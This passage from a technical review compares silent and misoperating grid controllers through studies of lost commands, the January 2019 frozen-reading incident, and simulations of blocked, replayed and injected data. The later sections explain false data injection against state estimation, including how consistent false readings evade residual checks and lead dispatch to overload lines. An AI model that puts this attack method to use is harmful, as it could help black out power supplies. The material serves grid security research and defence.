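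Control engineers meet the same choice whenever a controller sends its commands over an unreliable link. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, studied it for processes that obey a simple equation. With a single variable, it is

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k$$

where $x_k$ is the deviation from the target at step $k$, $u_k$ is the correction the actuator applies, and $a$ describes how the deviation develops if nobody corrects it.

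If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the deviation shrinks by itself and silence does little harm. Schenato's main example has $a$ = 1.2, so the deviation grows by 20% at every step, like the tilt of a broom balanced upright on a hand. Without a correction, it reaches 6.2 times its original size after ten steps and 38 times after twenty. The formula $\lambda T \Delta$ fails here because any small deviation is enough to start the growth, and the damage rises exponentially with the length of the silence.

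Intermittent silence is tolerable up to a limit. Suppose the link loses each command with probability $\nu$, the actuator applies no correction when a command is lost, and every command that arrives cancels the deviation completely. The squared deviation then becomes zero after an arrival and grows by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44 after a loss. On average it changes by a factor of 1.44$\nu$ per step, so it shrinks to zero only if $\nu$ is less than 1/1.44, or about 69.4%. The limit is the same if the actuator holds its last correction when a command is lost. Above this limit, no rule that sets the correction in fixed proportion to the deviation can stabilise the process with either strategy.

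Below the limit, the two strategies can perform very differently. Take $a$ = 1.2 and a starting deviation of 1. The first command, a correction of −1.2, arrives and brings the deviation to zero. The link then loses the next two commands. An actuator that applies zero correction when a command is lost leaves the deviation at zero. One that holds the last command keeps applying −1.2, which pushes the deviation to −1.2 and then to −2.64. Holding turns a silent link into a misoperation because the actuator keeps applying a correction that is no longer needed.

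A designer can reduce the overshoot by making each correction gentler. If the link loses half of the commands, the best correction is 0.375 times the deviation for an actuator that holds the last command, compared with 1.2 times for one that drops to zero. The gentler corrections take longer to work. By Schenato's formulas, the expected total of the squared deviations is 8.2 for holding and 3.6 for dropping to zero.

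That comparison does not penalize large corrections. If they are penalized and the link loses few commands, holding the last command does better. The best corrections are then small and change slowly, so the last one is usually still close to right. Near the limit, where long runs of lost commands are common, dropping to zero does better again. Schenato concludes that neither strategy is always superior, even for a process with a single variable.

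Zero in Schenato's equation means no correction, not zero output. A power station that makes no correction stays at its current output. But if a lost link makes a 500 MW station shut down, the silence causes a 500 MW disturbance. The effect of silence therefore depends partly on a setting in the equipment that receives the commands.

### The frozen reading of January 2019

A controller can also hold an old value at its input. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes how a telecommunication line between a substation in Austria and one in Germany failed on 9 January 2019. The equipment transmitted a reading only when it changed, so the failure looked the same as a steady power flow. The balancing controller of the German operator TenneT, which does the same job as automatic generation control,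 kept using the last reading it had, an export to Austria of 723 MW over four power lines.

Wind generation in Germany then fell from 34,000 MW to 4,000 MW. The true export shrank and at times became an import of up to 330 MW. The controller calculated a surplus that didn't exist and ordered generators to reduce output, as in the earlier example of the faulty frequency meter. The error reached about 1,000 MW, while the controller's own figures showed the region in balance. The centres that coordinate Europe's grid took more than 20 hours to notice the low frequency. TenneT's first check missed the fault because the controller's backup reading was a copy of the frozen one.

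The frequency was only about 0.03 hertz too low on average. But on the evening of 10 January, the error coincided with one of the swings that occur when generators change their output on the hour to follow market schedules. The frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation from the nominal 50 since 2006. An automatic scheme in France cut industrial load by about 1,700 MW, and the frequency recovered.

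ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the analysis, says that security of supply was never endangered. According to the full report, however, almost all of the fast reserves were in use at that moment, and the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further cuts in load. A follow-up, ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, concludes that such a deviation is usually no threat by itself but becomes one in combination with another event.

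TenneT's controller was misoperating, but as with a silent controller, the harm depended on a second disturbance arriving before anyone had fixed the first problem. A wrong command can start a cascade by itself only if its effect exceeds the grid's margin at that moment. A smaller error uses up part of that margin, and may do so for a long time because nothing has visibly stopped. TenneT's error lasted 44 hours, compared with 77 minutes for the average control-centre outage in North America.

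## What do simulations show when both kinds of failure are run in one model?

In simulations that include both kinds of failure, wrong commands can black out a healthy grid, while a silent controller causes damage once a fault is under way. The simulations don't show how much worse one failure is than the other, because none of them makes the same controller fail both ways in the same grid state. Some of the results also follow directly from the models' assumptions.

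Min and Varadharajan (2016) noted in *Cascading Attacks Against Smart Grid Using Control Command Disaggregation and Services* that most research on injecting false information into grids dealt with meter data, and that hardly anyone had looked at false commands.

### Blocked, replayed and injected data

*On modeling of electrical cyber-physical systems considering cyber security* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) presents a cascade model that separates the routes information can take. Channel 1 carries measurements from the power nodes to a control centre. Channel 2 carries the centre's orders to generators and loads, and channel 3 carries its orders to circuit breakers. Each line also has a local channel that reaches its own breaker without going through the centre. A power node that loses contact keeps running, as in the Intermediate variant of Korkali and colleagues.

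The model responds to an overloaded line in four steps, and each channel serves at least one of them. The table shows what happens at each step when someone blocks the data, replays old data or injects false data.

| Step | Normal response | Blocked | Replayed | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local channel | The breaker opens the overloaded line | The line stays on, overloaded | Not modelled | The breaker opens a line that has no fault |
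| 2. Channel 1 | The centre learns of the fault and decides on a 10% cut in generation or load | The centre hears nothing and keeps its previous decision | The centre repeats a decision from an earlier moment | The centre's decision takes a false value |
| 3. Channel 2 | Generators or loads carry out the cut | No new order arrives | They carry out an old order | They carry out a false order |
| 4. Channel 3 | The breaker closes the line again | The line stays open | The breaker returns to an earlier position | Not modelled |

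Blocking data silences part of the control system, and injecting false data makes it misoperate. Engineers usually use the term "false data injection" only for altered measurements, but this model also allows false orders on channel 2.

Replayed data can cause either kind of failure, or no harm at all. If the data was recorded when the grid needed no correction, the replayed order is to change nothing, so the 10% cut never happens and the result is the same as if the data had been blocked. If it was recorded when the grid needed the same 10% cut, the replayed order is correct by luck. A correct order is even more likely at step 4, which is meant to close the line, because the line was probably closed when the data was recorded. Wang and colleagues conclude that replay disturbs the grid only with some probability.

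They argue that injected data can cause a larger failure more easily because the attacker can choose the size of the false order. This is a reason to think injection is worse than replay, but it doesn't settle whether injection is worse than blocking.

The simulations used a standard 39-bus test grid divided into three regions, each with its own control centre. Every line could carry 1.6 times its base load. Damage was measured as the fraction of power nodes still connected at the end. Injected data was represented by a bias equal to 20% of the power in one region, twice the size of the normal 10% correction and in the opposite direction.

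The study plots its results as a point for each of 45 starting lines, without averages or a ranking, so it doesn't quantify how much more damage injected data do than blocked data. Blocked data may lead to a severe failure, according to the study. The study omits the replay results because they depend on which moment was recorded.

Even with averages, the comparison would be uneven, because runs with blocked data begin after a line has overloaded, while the scenario for injected data begins in normal operation and the false order is supposed to cause the overload. The plot sorts both sets of results by the first line to overload, so it is unclear whether the injected-data runs also had an initial fault. This matters because a 20% bias may be harmless on a healthy grid. DC power flow is linear, so if the bias applied in all three regions at once, every flow would rise by 20%, to 75% of capacity,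 and nothing would overload. A bias in one region can raise some flows by more than 20%, because it also changes the power crossing the region's borders.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of silence more clearly by comparing their controlled grid with an identical one in which the centre never corrected generation or load. Both started from the same overloaded lines. The controlled grid was more robust on test grids of 9, 14, 30 and 39 buses. On the 39-bus grid, the difference was largest when the overloaded line was connected to a generator. The model shows the harm from silence after an overload, but there is no equally clear figure for the harm from a wrong order.

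### Frozen and falsified loads on a 14-bus grid

Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, simulated a day on a 14-bus grid in 144 steps, using a full alternating-current calculation that includes voltages. They report that "denial of data" caused the largest physical disturbance. The name suggests withheld data, which would make silence the worst failure, but in this study it means false load values. The three types are:

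- **Denial of service.** The loads freeze at their last values for 31 steps. This is the silent case.
- **Denial of data.** The load at selected buses is multiplied by 1.5 for 31 steps.
- **False data injection.** The voltage readings are too high by 0.1 of the nominal voltage for 31 steps.

Power losses in the lines averaged 16.9 MW with falsified loads, 13.2 MW with false voltage readings and 9.3 MW with frozen loads, compared with 13.3 MW under true conditions. These losses support the ranking. Tossa and colleagues also write that falsified loads led to more voltage violations, but their table lists fewer for falsified loads (182) than for false voltage readings (224) or frozen loads (248).

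The ranking mostly reflects where each change enters the calculation. The simulation puts the falsified loads into the power-flow equations, so the grid has to supply 50% more power at those buses. In practice, a false meter reading would have that effect only if it misled a controller into changing something physical. The simulation adds the false voltage readings after it has solved the equations, so they can't affect the grid.

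Freezing the loads also changes the physical grid, although a real loss of data would not limit how much power customers use. If the time in the published load formula counts steps, the load was about 14% below its average when the freeze began, which would explain the low losses. A freeze at the daily peak would have raised the losses.

No controller in this simulation acts on the corrupted data. Tossa and colleagues leave that feedback to future work. Their results help show how a small grid responds to a changed load, but they provide little evidence about whether a silent or a misoperating controller does more damage.

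### False trips and delayed messages in dynamic models

Dynamic models calculate the grid's frequency and voltage from moment to moment, so they can include the protection that disconnects generators and customers. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, Semertzis's 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used a dynamic version of the 39-bus grid with 27 substations. In one set of runs, false commands opened every line breaker at a single substation at once, and this was repeated for each substation.

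Four of the 27 cases ended in a partial or complete blackout. In others, the grid lost generators but settled after automatic load shedding. Smaller false commands seldom did serious damage. Disconnecting the load at one substation caused a blackout in one of 19 cases, when that load was 22% of the grid's total. Disconnecting one generating unit caused a blackout in one of ten cases, when the unit represented the connection to a larger outside grid. These shares are rough values of $q$ in the expected-harm formula for one operating state, assuming no operator steps in.

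In one of the blackouts, the false commands cut the link between two areas, and the power moved to other lines. Relays opened the first of these lines 1.6 seconds later, and within 3.6 seconds two generators had disconnected. Automatic load shedding then reduced demand in several steps, but it cut too much and the frequency rose too high. About 20 seconds after the false commands, the remaining generators disconnected to protect themselves, leaving only the outside grid running. The protection devices were following their settings, and their combined response turned the loss of one substation into a blackout.

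The timing of the commands also mattered. When the breakers at a substation opened two seconds apart instead of together, the damage depended on their order at eight substations. At one of these, 117 of the 120 possible orders had a fairly small effect and three led to major outages. A single simulated run of a wrong command can therefore misrepresent its average effect.

A wrong set-point could also have little effect until something else happened. In another run, a false voltage setting at one generator disturbed the grid but left it intact. Five seconds later, a false command opened a line at another substation, and most of the grid blacked out. Opening all the lines at either substation alone had not caused a blackout. The false setting had used up some of the grid's margin, much as TenneT's frozen reading did.

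Semertzis also flooded the communication network with traffic. The round-trip time for messages between one substation and the control centre rose from 50 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. This had almost no physical effect, because local protection and control did not depend on those messages.

This result covers only quiet conditions. No fault was under way, and the model assumes that operators take no corrective action, so the control centre could not help even when its messages arrived on time. During the blackout just described, an order that took six seconds would have come after the first lines and generators were lost. Parandehgheibi and colleagues started all their runs with failed generators and found that losing contact could make the damage worse.

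### A comparison in which the late command did more damage

*Experimental Impact Analysis of Cyberattacks in Power Systems using Digital Real-Time Testbeds* (Katuri, Zografopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested late and wrong commands on the same small grid, with a diesel generator, 1 MW of rooftop solar, a 1 MW battery and 4 MW of load. The control loop included a physical protection relay connected to the simulation.

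In one test, a short circuit occurred on a feeder (a line that supplies customers) and the command to open the breaker took effect two seconds late. The voltage fell so low that both the battery and the solar plant disconnected, and the grid lost 2 MW of sources. In another test, a false set-point raised the solar plant's output. The higher current triggered the plant's relay, which disconnected only the solar plant, a loss of 1 MW.

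Silence did more harm here than the wrong set-point, the reverse of the two-line example, for the reason given there: the silence came after the disturbance had begun. A working relay also limited the damage from the wrong set-point to one plant. A wrong set-point might have done more damage in a grid already suffering a short circuit, but Katuri and colleagues did not test that combination.

A second set of tests measured silence in frequency control. A smaller grid with 1.1 MW of generation and 1.2 MW of load lost its connection to the main grid, and its controller immediately ordered a 300 kW block of homes to disconnect. The order arrived late by different amounts:

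| Delay | Effect on a 60-hertz grid |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Frequency fell below 59.5 hertz, then recovered |
| 5 seconds | Frequency fell below 56 hertz, then recovered |
| 15 seconds | Frequency fell below 55 hertz; the generator stayed overloaded for more than 10 seconds and the grid blacked out |

The shortage was only about 100 kW, and the generator could cover it for a few seconds by running above its rating. The damage therefore rose sharply once the silence lasted longer than that. These tests did not include a wrong frequency-control command for comparison. Newer dynamic work on frequency control, such as *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on false measurements.

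### A virus that silences controllers and opens lines

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading Failures Analysis Considering Extreme Virus Propagation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined the two failures in each infected device. In their model, a virus spreads from node to node through the control network. An infected node can no longer exchange data, so it is silent towards the control centre, and it also gives the power line it controls a harmful command to open.

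The model counts the two effects separately. Some lines open because their node is infected. Others become overloaded and suffer lasting damage because the control centre's order to disconnect them doesn't get through in time. In 1,000 runs on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines, the average numbers were:

| Control network | Infected nodes can recover? | Lines forced open | Lines damaged because control was lost |
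|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread of links | No | 148.2 | 0.2 |
| A few large hubs | No | 143.0 | 3.4 |
| Even spread of links | Yes | 148.2 | 0.1 |
| A few large hubs | Yes | 143.1 | 1.4 |

The forced openings outnumber the losses from silence by at least 40 to one, but this ratio does not measure how much worse misoperation is. The model assumes that every infection opens a line, while silence can damage a line only if that line is overloaded first. Once the virus has opened most of the lines, few are left for silence to damage. In one respect, though, the model overstates the role of silence, because it sends every order to open an overloaded line through the control centre. On a real grid, a local relay would often open the line by itself.

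Hubs make silence more harmful because many messages pass through them, so one infected hub can cut off healthy nodes. Recovery reduces the losses from silence (from 3.4 lines to 1.4 in the network with hubs) because recovered nodes can pass on orders again, but it has almost no effect on the forced openings. Restoring communication late can still help with overloads that haven't yet done damage, but in this model it can't undo commands that have already taken effect.

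### Load-shedding orders that arrive too late

A control centre's order can also be right when calculated but arrive after the grid has changed. Lu, Wei and Lu (2017) studied this in *How They Interact?*, using a 57-bus grid with 80 lines and about 1,250 MW of load. Each line could carry only 1.1 times its normal flow. After one random line failed, a control centre calculated the smallest amount of load to shed and sent the orders.

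The cascade stops if the orders arrive before the next line fails. Orders that arrive later shed too little load, because they were calculated before that failure. The centre then has to recalculate while the overload spreads.

The results depended strongly on the average delay on each communication link. At 0.1 milliseconds, 8 lines failed on average and the grid lost about 60 MW. At 10 milliseconds, 47 lines failed and the grid lost 650 MW, about half of its load. At the longer delay, a cruder method did better than the control centre and saved more than 130 MW. In this method, devices next to a failed line immediately shed a preset amount of load without communicating first.

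The analysis behind these simulations assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average total delay is $D$ and the next line fails after a time $\tau$, then

$$P(\text{order arrives too late}) = e^{-\tau/D}$$

For a delay averaging 50 milliseconds and a line that fails after 10, the order is too late 82% of the time. For a cascade to continue through $m$ more failures, it is enough that each order misses the next failure. If the delays are independent, the chance of this is

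$$e^{-(\tau_1+\tau_2+\dots+\tau_m)/D}$$

The true chance of at least $m$ failures is higher, because a cascade can also continue in other ways. Larger communication networks have longer average delays, which make central control less reliable. In the simulations, adding communication nodes raised the chance of losing at least 40% of the power lines to 38% with wired links and 57% with wireless ones.

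The study's weakness is that its simulated cascade ends in about 80 milliseconds. In Semertzis's dynamic model, the first overloaded line opened after 1.6 seconds. With that interval and an average delay of 50 milliseconds, the formula puts the probability of a late order at practically zero. Overloads that heat a line until it sags usually take even longer. The study is good evidence that a late order can be too small, but it exaggerates how often ordinary network delays would cause this. Delays of several seconds, like those Katuri and colleagues tested, are the realistic concern.

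A follow-up study by Wei, Lu and colleagues, *How Can Cyber-Physical Interdependence Affect the Mitigation of Cascading Power Failure?*, added a failure in which orders never arrive because the receiving device has lost power. It compared three cases on grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses. In the first, every communication device had backup power. In the second, devices lost power when the grid around them did, and the control centre had information on which ones were down. In the third, the centre lacked that information and kept sending orders as if every device still worked.

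Early in a cascade, the three cases were about equally good at stopping it. After many lines had failed, backup power did best and the uninformed centre did worst. On the 118-bus grid, the differences in supplied load were negligible after four line failures but reached 300 MW after 20.

The same kind of device goes silent in the last two cases, but the centre has correct information about the grid in only one of them. In the simplest case of the analysis, if a fraction $a$ of the devices still has power, an uninformed centre is $a$ times as likely to stop the cascade as an informed one. With 80% of devices working, its chance of success is a fifth lower. False information does only mild harm here because the misdirected orders are not carried out. The study doesn't include orders that reach working equipment and overload a line, which could do more harm.

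### Why the results don't add up to one ratio

| Study | System | Failures | Damage measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2016) | 39 buses, DC power flow | Blocked data after an overload; injected data | Fraction of nodes still connected | Plotted for each starting line, without averages |
| Tossa and colleagues | 14 buses, full power flow | Frozen loads; falsified loads; false voltage readings | Average line losses | 9.3 MW; 16.9 MW; 13.2 MW |
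| Semertzis | 39 buses, dynamic | Delayed messages; false commands to open all lines at a substation | Index of load, frequency, voltage and equipment lost | About zero; partial or full blackout in 4 of 27 cases |
| Katuri and colleagues | Small grid, dynamic | Late command during a short circuit; wrong solar set-point | Sources disconnected | Battery and solar plant; solar plant only |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues (2019) | 118 buses, simplified dynamics | Lost control; lines forced open by a virus | Lines lost to each cause | 0.1–3.4; 143–148 |
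| Lu, Wei and Lu | 57 buses, DC power flow | Late shedding orders | Lines and load lost | 8 lines and 60 MW at 0.1 ms per link; 47 lines and 650 MW at 10 ms |
| Wei and colleagues | 57, 118 and 300 buses, DC power flow | Orders to dead devices, with an informed or uninformed centre | Chance of stopping the cascade | Similar at first; later worst with an uninformed centre |

The damage measures can't be converted into one another. A node may still be connected after its customers have lost power, and a grid can lose many lines while supplying most of its load. Dissipating a few extra megawatts in the lines raises the cost of running the grid but isn't an outage.

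The simulated failures differ in size as much as the measures do. A false command that opens every line at a substation is a far larger intervention than a delay to its messages, and a virus that opens most of a grid's lines is larger still. The starting states differ too, and the spare capacity on each line ranges from 10% of normal flow in the load-shedding studies to 60% in the 39-bus model by Wang and colleagues. When spare capacity is only 10%, even a short silence after a fault can have severe consequences.

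The gap extends beyond these models. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a systematic review, reports that work on distributed control has not yet characterised the feedback between physical damage, sensor loss and control instability. A direct test would simulate the same line failure twice in a dynamic grid model, once with a control centre that sheds no load and once with a centre that sends a wrong order of realistic size, and measure the unserved demand in megawatts each time.

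## How can false data make a working controller cause a cascade?

A control centre whose programs work correctly can still overload a line if its data about the grid are false. Every few minutes, its dispatch program calculates the cheapest combination of power station outputs that keeps every line within its limit. If the data understate the flow on a line, the chosen outputs may put more power on that line than it can carry. The line's relay then disconnects it, and the power moves to other lines.

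Researchers mostly study this through false data injection, in which altered measurements lead the controller to act on a false picture of the system. In the simulation by Tossa and colleagues, no controller acted on the false readings, and Wang and colleagues (2016) chose the size of the wrong orders themselves. Studies of dispatch instead calculate which wrong orders a given set of false measurements would produce.

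### How a control centre checks its data

State estimation is the calculation by which a control centre infers the condition of the grid from its measurements. Meters are slightly inaccurate, so the centre collects more readings than it strictly needs and finds the grid state that fits them best. With DC power flow, the readings depend on the state in a simple way:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ lists the $m$ readings, $x$ lists the $n$ unknown voltage angles, and $e$ lists the meter errors. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the impedance of its lines. The best-fitting state is

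$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. The centre then calculates the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, which measures how far the readings are from the values that the estimated state implies. A residual above a chosen threshold indicates bad data.

Suppose a power station at A supplies 10 MW to town B and 70 MW to town C over three lines of equal impedance. The lines carry 30 MW from A to B, 50 MW from A to C and 20 MW from B to C. If C's angle is set to zero and the units are chosen so that an angle difference of 1 drives 1 MW, then

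$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 50 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Hx = \begin{pmatrix} 30 \\ 50 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

There are three readings for two unknowns, so one is redundant. The physics requires the A–C flow to equal the sum of the other two flows.

If the A–C meter wrongly reads 65 MW, no state fits all three readings. The best fit is 35, 60 and 25 MW, which differs from each reading by 5 MW, giving a residual of 8.7. With a typical meter error of 1 MW, an alarm threshold of 1.96 would give a false alarm 5% of the time. The residual here is well above that threshold, so this fault would trigger the alarm.

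Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some errors leave no trace in the residual, a result they first presented in 2009. Let $c$ be any change in the state, and add $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual is

$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) \rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$$

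The residual does not change, however large $c$ is. The test checks whether the readings are consistent with one another and with the model of the grid. The false readings are as consistent as the original ones, but they correspond to a state the grid is not in.

| Case | Readings (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Residual | Estimated demand at B | Estimated demand at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 30, 50, 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
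| One faulty meter | 30, 65, 20 | 8.7 | 10 | 85 |
| Consistent false readings | 35, 45, 10 | 0 | 25 | 55 |

### Demand that appears to move

In the last row of the table, 15 MW of demand appears to have moved from C to B, while the total is still 80 MW. This is load redistribution, which *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) defines as raising the load readings at some nodes and lowering them at others, with the total unchanged and the line readings adjusted so that power still balances at every node.

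Because the total in the false data is right, the control centre orders the right amount of generation but in the wrong places. The frequency stays normal, so the governors and automatic generation control have nothing to correct. TenneT's frozen reading, by contrast, made total generation too low, and the low frequency eventually revealed the error.

*Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems* (Yuan, Li and Ren, 2011) uses a two-level optimisation to find the most damaging attack, and tests it on a 14-bus grid. At the upper level, an attacker with limited resources chooses which false loads to inject. At the lower level, the control centre takes those loads as true and finds the least costly response. The attacker has to allow for that response, because false loads do no physical harm until the control centre acts on them.

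False data can cause immediate damage, such as expensive generation and unnecessary load shedding, or delayed damage, when lines that are actually overloaded trip. *Quantitative Analysis of Load Redistribution Attacks in Power Systems* (Yuan, Li and Ren, 2012) uses a three-level model to find the worst delayed damage, so its results don't indicate how much damage a typical error would do.

### A 100 MW line carrying 115 MW

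Suppose a town uses 120 MW. A line running at its 100 MW limit brings in power from distant stations, and a local plant that costs more to run supplies the other 20 MW. False data then make 15 MW of the town's demand appear to be elsewhere. The control centre's screen shows the town using 105 MW and the line carrying 85 MW, so the line seems to have room for another 15 MW of the cheaper power.

The dispatch program therefore cuts the local plant from 20 MW to 5 MW and orders 15 MW more from a distant station.

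| | True value (MW) | Value on the screen (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Town's demand | 120 | 105 |
| Flow on the line before the order | 100 | 85 |
| Local plant after the order | 5 | 5 |
| Flow on the line after the order | 115 | 100 |

The line is now 15% over its limit, although the screen shows it exactly at the limit. The order would have been the best available if the data had been true. If the dispatch program had been silent, the local plant would have stayed at 20 MW and the line at 100 MW.

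*A Detection Mechanism Against Load-Redistribution Attacks in Smart Grids* (2019) gives a similar example with two loads of 100 MW each. Moving 5 MW of apparent demand from one load to the other led the dispatch program to put 34 MW on a line with a 30 MW limit, an overload of 13%. Moving 10 MW raised the overload to about 27%.

An error in the opposite direction causes immediate damage. If the screen shows 15 MW too much demand in the town, the line appears to carry 115 MW when it carries 100. If the local plant can't produce more, the control centre sheds 15 MW of load to relieve an overload that doesn't exist.

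### From one overload to a cascade

The line's relay measures the real current, so the false data don't affect its reading. If the overload lasts long enough, the relay opens the line. The town then has 5 MW of local generation for 120 MW of demand and will probably black out. In a grid with parallel routes, the 115 MW would shift to other lines and might overload those too.

Che, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks Induced Sequential Outages in Power Systems*, studied this sequence on a 118-bus grid. They identified critical lines, then calculated false data that would make the dispatch program overload them. They aimed to trip several lines in a chosen order and so cause further failures. They conclude that such a sequence has a high chance of occurring once the false data are in place.

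A related study, *Revealing Impacts of Cyber Attacks on Power Grids Vulnerability to Cascading Failures* (2019), explains why overloads matter. Cascades often start with several components failing together. Planners usually treat such combinations as very unlikely, but a wrong dispatch can make them plausible by overloading the components. In a hypothetical example, if two lines each fail independently once a year, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in 77 million. If a wrong dispatch overloads both and gives each a 10% chance of tripping in that hour, the chance rises to one in 100. The study first screened the 118-bus grid for combinations that overloads would make likely, then tested whether each led to a cascade.

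Whether the overload leads to a cascade also depends on whether operators notice it in time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Vulnerability of N-1 Secure Power Systems to Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, criticise the sequential-outage and load-redistribution studies for assuming that operators do nothing before the relay acts. They argue that operators could in practice detect and relieve the overload, because load redistribution can't hide it.

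That is true only if the line's own reading is correct. In the town example, a working meter would show 115 MW, and the operators could raise the local plant's output again. The screen shows 100 MW because the false data also cover the line, and these data must be updated after the dispatch changes. An error that stays consistent across many readings for long enough is much more dangerous than a single false value.

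### What solar power changes

Studies of load redistribution usually assume that generator readings are true, because the control centre can check them with the power station's staff. Small solar plants often lack this direct contact, so *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (Verma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes false solar readings as well as false load readings.

The study used a 118-bus grid with 4,242 MW of demand and treated 35 of its 54 generators as solar plants. Its 16 scenarios used real solar data from four times of day on four days in different seasons. The false data could change each load reading by up to 50% and, in the main runs, each solar reading by up to 50% as well, but the load and solar totals stayed the same.

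| False data | Load shed (MW) | Added operating cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Loads only, at night | 76 | $8,700 |
| Solar readings only, at peak output | 34 | $3,250 |
| Loads and solar readings, at peak output | 126 | $24,100 |

At night there is no solar output to misreport, so only the load readings can be false. The load shed was two-thirds higher at peak solar output than at night, and it reached 235 MW when the solar readings could be wrong by up to 75%.

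These figures show how false data could lead a control centre to shed load unnecessarily. They don't measure a cascade, because the model stops at the dispatch decision and never trips a line. The worst case in the table is about 3% of demand. A 50% error in a load is also much larger than most studies assume could go unnoticed. *Detection and Localization of Load Redistribution Attacks on Large Scale Systems* (2019) explains that operators would easily spot a large change in load over a short time, and puts the usual limit at 20%. The 15 MW error in the town example is within that limit, at 12.5% of the town's demand.

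### Does the N-1 criterion prevent the overload?

The town's line starts at its limit, which a grid that follows the N-1 criterion would normally avoid. In *N − 1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues used an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid to test how much this matters. Their dispatch program also had to keep lines within their limits after the loss of any one of many lines or transformers.

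In normal operation, false data caused no overload, even when Chu and colleagues targeted the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers and let the false loads differ from the true ones by 90%. Earlier studies found overloads because they used a simpler dispatch model. In one test, that simpler model predicted an overload on a transformer that was actually at 77% of its limit. The realistic dispatch program was restricting power because of other limits, which the false loads didn't affect, so the flow through the transformer hardly changed.

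The false data could still remove the grid's protection against the next failure. Chu and colleagues targeted 25 lines and transformers that would be close to their limits after an outage elsewhere. In eight cases, the wrong dispatch meant the outage would cause an overload, usually of less than 10%. In one case, a line would carry 112% of its emergency limit after the outage, while the operator's screen showed no violation.

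As with TenneT's error, the damage in such a grid depends on a second event. If the critical outage happens once a year on average and the false data last for a day, the chance that they coincide is about 0.27%. Even if they do, an overload of a few percent takes time to heat the line, and operators may be able to restore the lost equipment before the line gets too hot. Chu and colleagues add that an attacker who could cause the outage deliberately could probably black out the grid by opening lines, without any false data.

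Zhou and colleagues studied an outage combined with false data. In their three-bus example, false data move 60 MW of apparent demand, and the control centre raises one generator from 430 to 490 MW. According to the false data, the remaining line would carry a safe 230 MW if another line failed. It would actually carry 290 MW and be overloaded. Further false readings then hide the overload from the operators. In simulations on grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, they found that this combination could trip a second line and even start a cascade.

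The two studies are compatible. Both find that false data can leave an N-1 secure grid unprotected after an outage, but Chu and colleagues consider the necessary outage unlikely, while Zhou and colleagues assume it happens. The N-1 criterion makes it much harder for false data to start a cascade but doesn't rule it out.

### How much would an attacker need to know and control?

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows $H$ and can change the right readings. They point out that both are hard. The grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and unexpected failures, the current layout is normally available only in the control centre, and many meters are in protected substations.

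The number of readings an attacker must falsify depends on the goal. On a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one chosen state variable to a false value by changing the readings of ten meters. This shows that the state estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't show that a line will overload. Chu and colleagues did produce overloads after an outage, but in one case they had to falsify measurements across more than 800 of the 2,000 buses. Keeping each false load close to its true value made detection less likely but required changes over a wider area.

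Real grids don't follow the linear equations exactly. *A Flow Graph–Based Scalable Critical Branch Identification Approach for AC State Estimation* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most work on load redistribution still uses linear state estimation. In a full power-flow model, $Hx$ becomes a nonlinear function $h(x)$. Changing the measurements by $h(x + c) - h(x)$ still leaves the residual as it was, but this change depends on the current state $x$ as well as on the layout of the grid. The residual check can therefore still miss false data, although errors calculated from the linear model may change the residual.

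In *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks*, Iranpour and Narimani (2025) found a trade-off between how much false data raises a line's apparent flow and how well it avoids detection. Using a full power-flow model of a 39-bus grid, they required the false data to raise the apparent flow on one line by at least 30%. The smallest change to the data that achieved this raised the flow by exactly 30%, while a change chosen without regard to size made the apparent flow more than four times as large. The larger change also left a much higher residual, so a control centre would be more likely to detect it.

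### What detectors could do in 2026

Newer detectors look for patterns that the residual test misses. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, designed a detector for small, consistent errors. It scales new readings in a way that preserves the physical relationships between them, then compares them with patterns in past data. In their simulations, false data shifted the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed near 0.00005.

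The detector identified the false data on grids of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. Of the learned detectors used for comparison, two worked well on the 14-bus grid, but on larger grids they had trouble locating the false data and gave false alarms. A third missed the false data on the 14-bus grid but did better on larger ones. All the methods became unreliable when random meter error exceeded about 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the reference value used for scaling. Li and colleagues describe that level as typical of modern grid sensors, so the detector would probably be unreliable with noisier ones.

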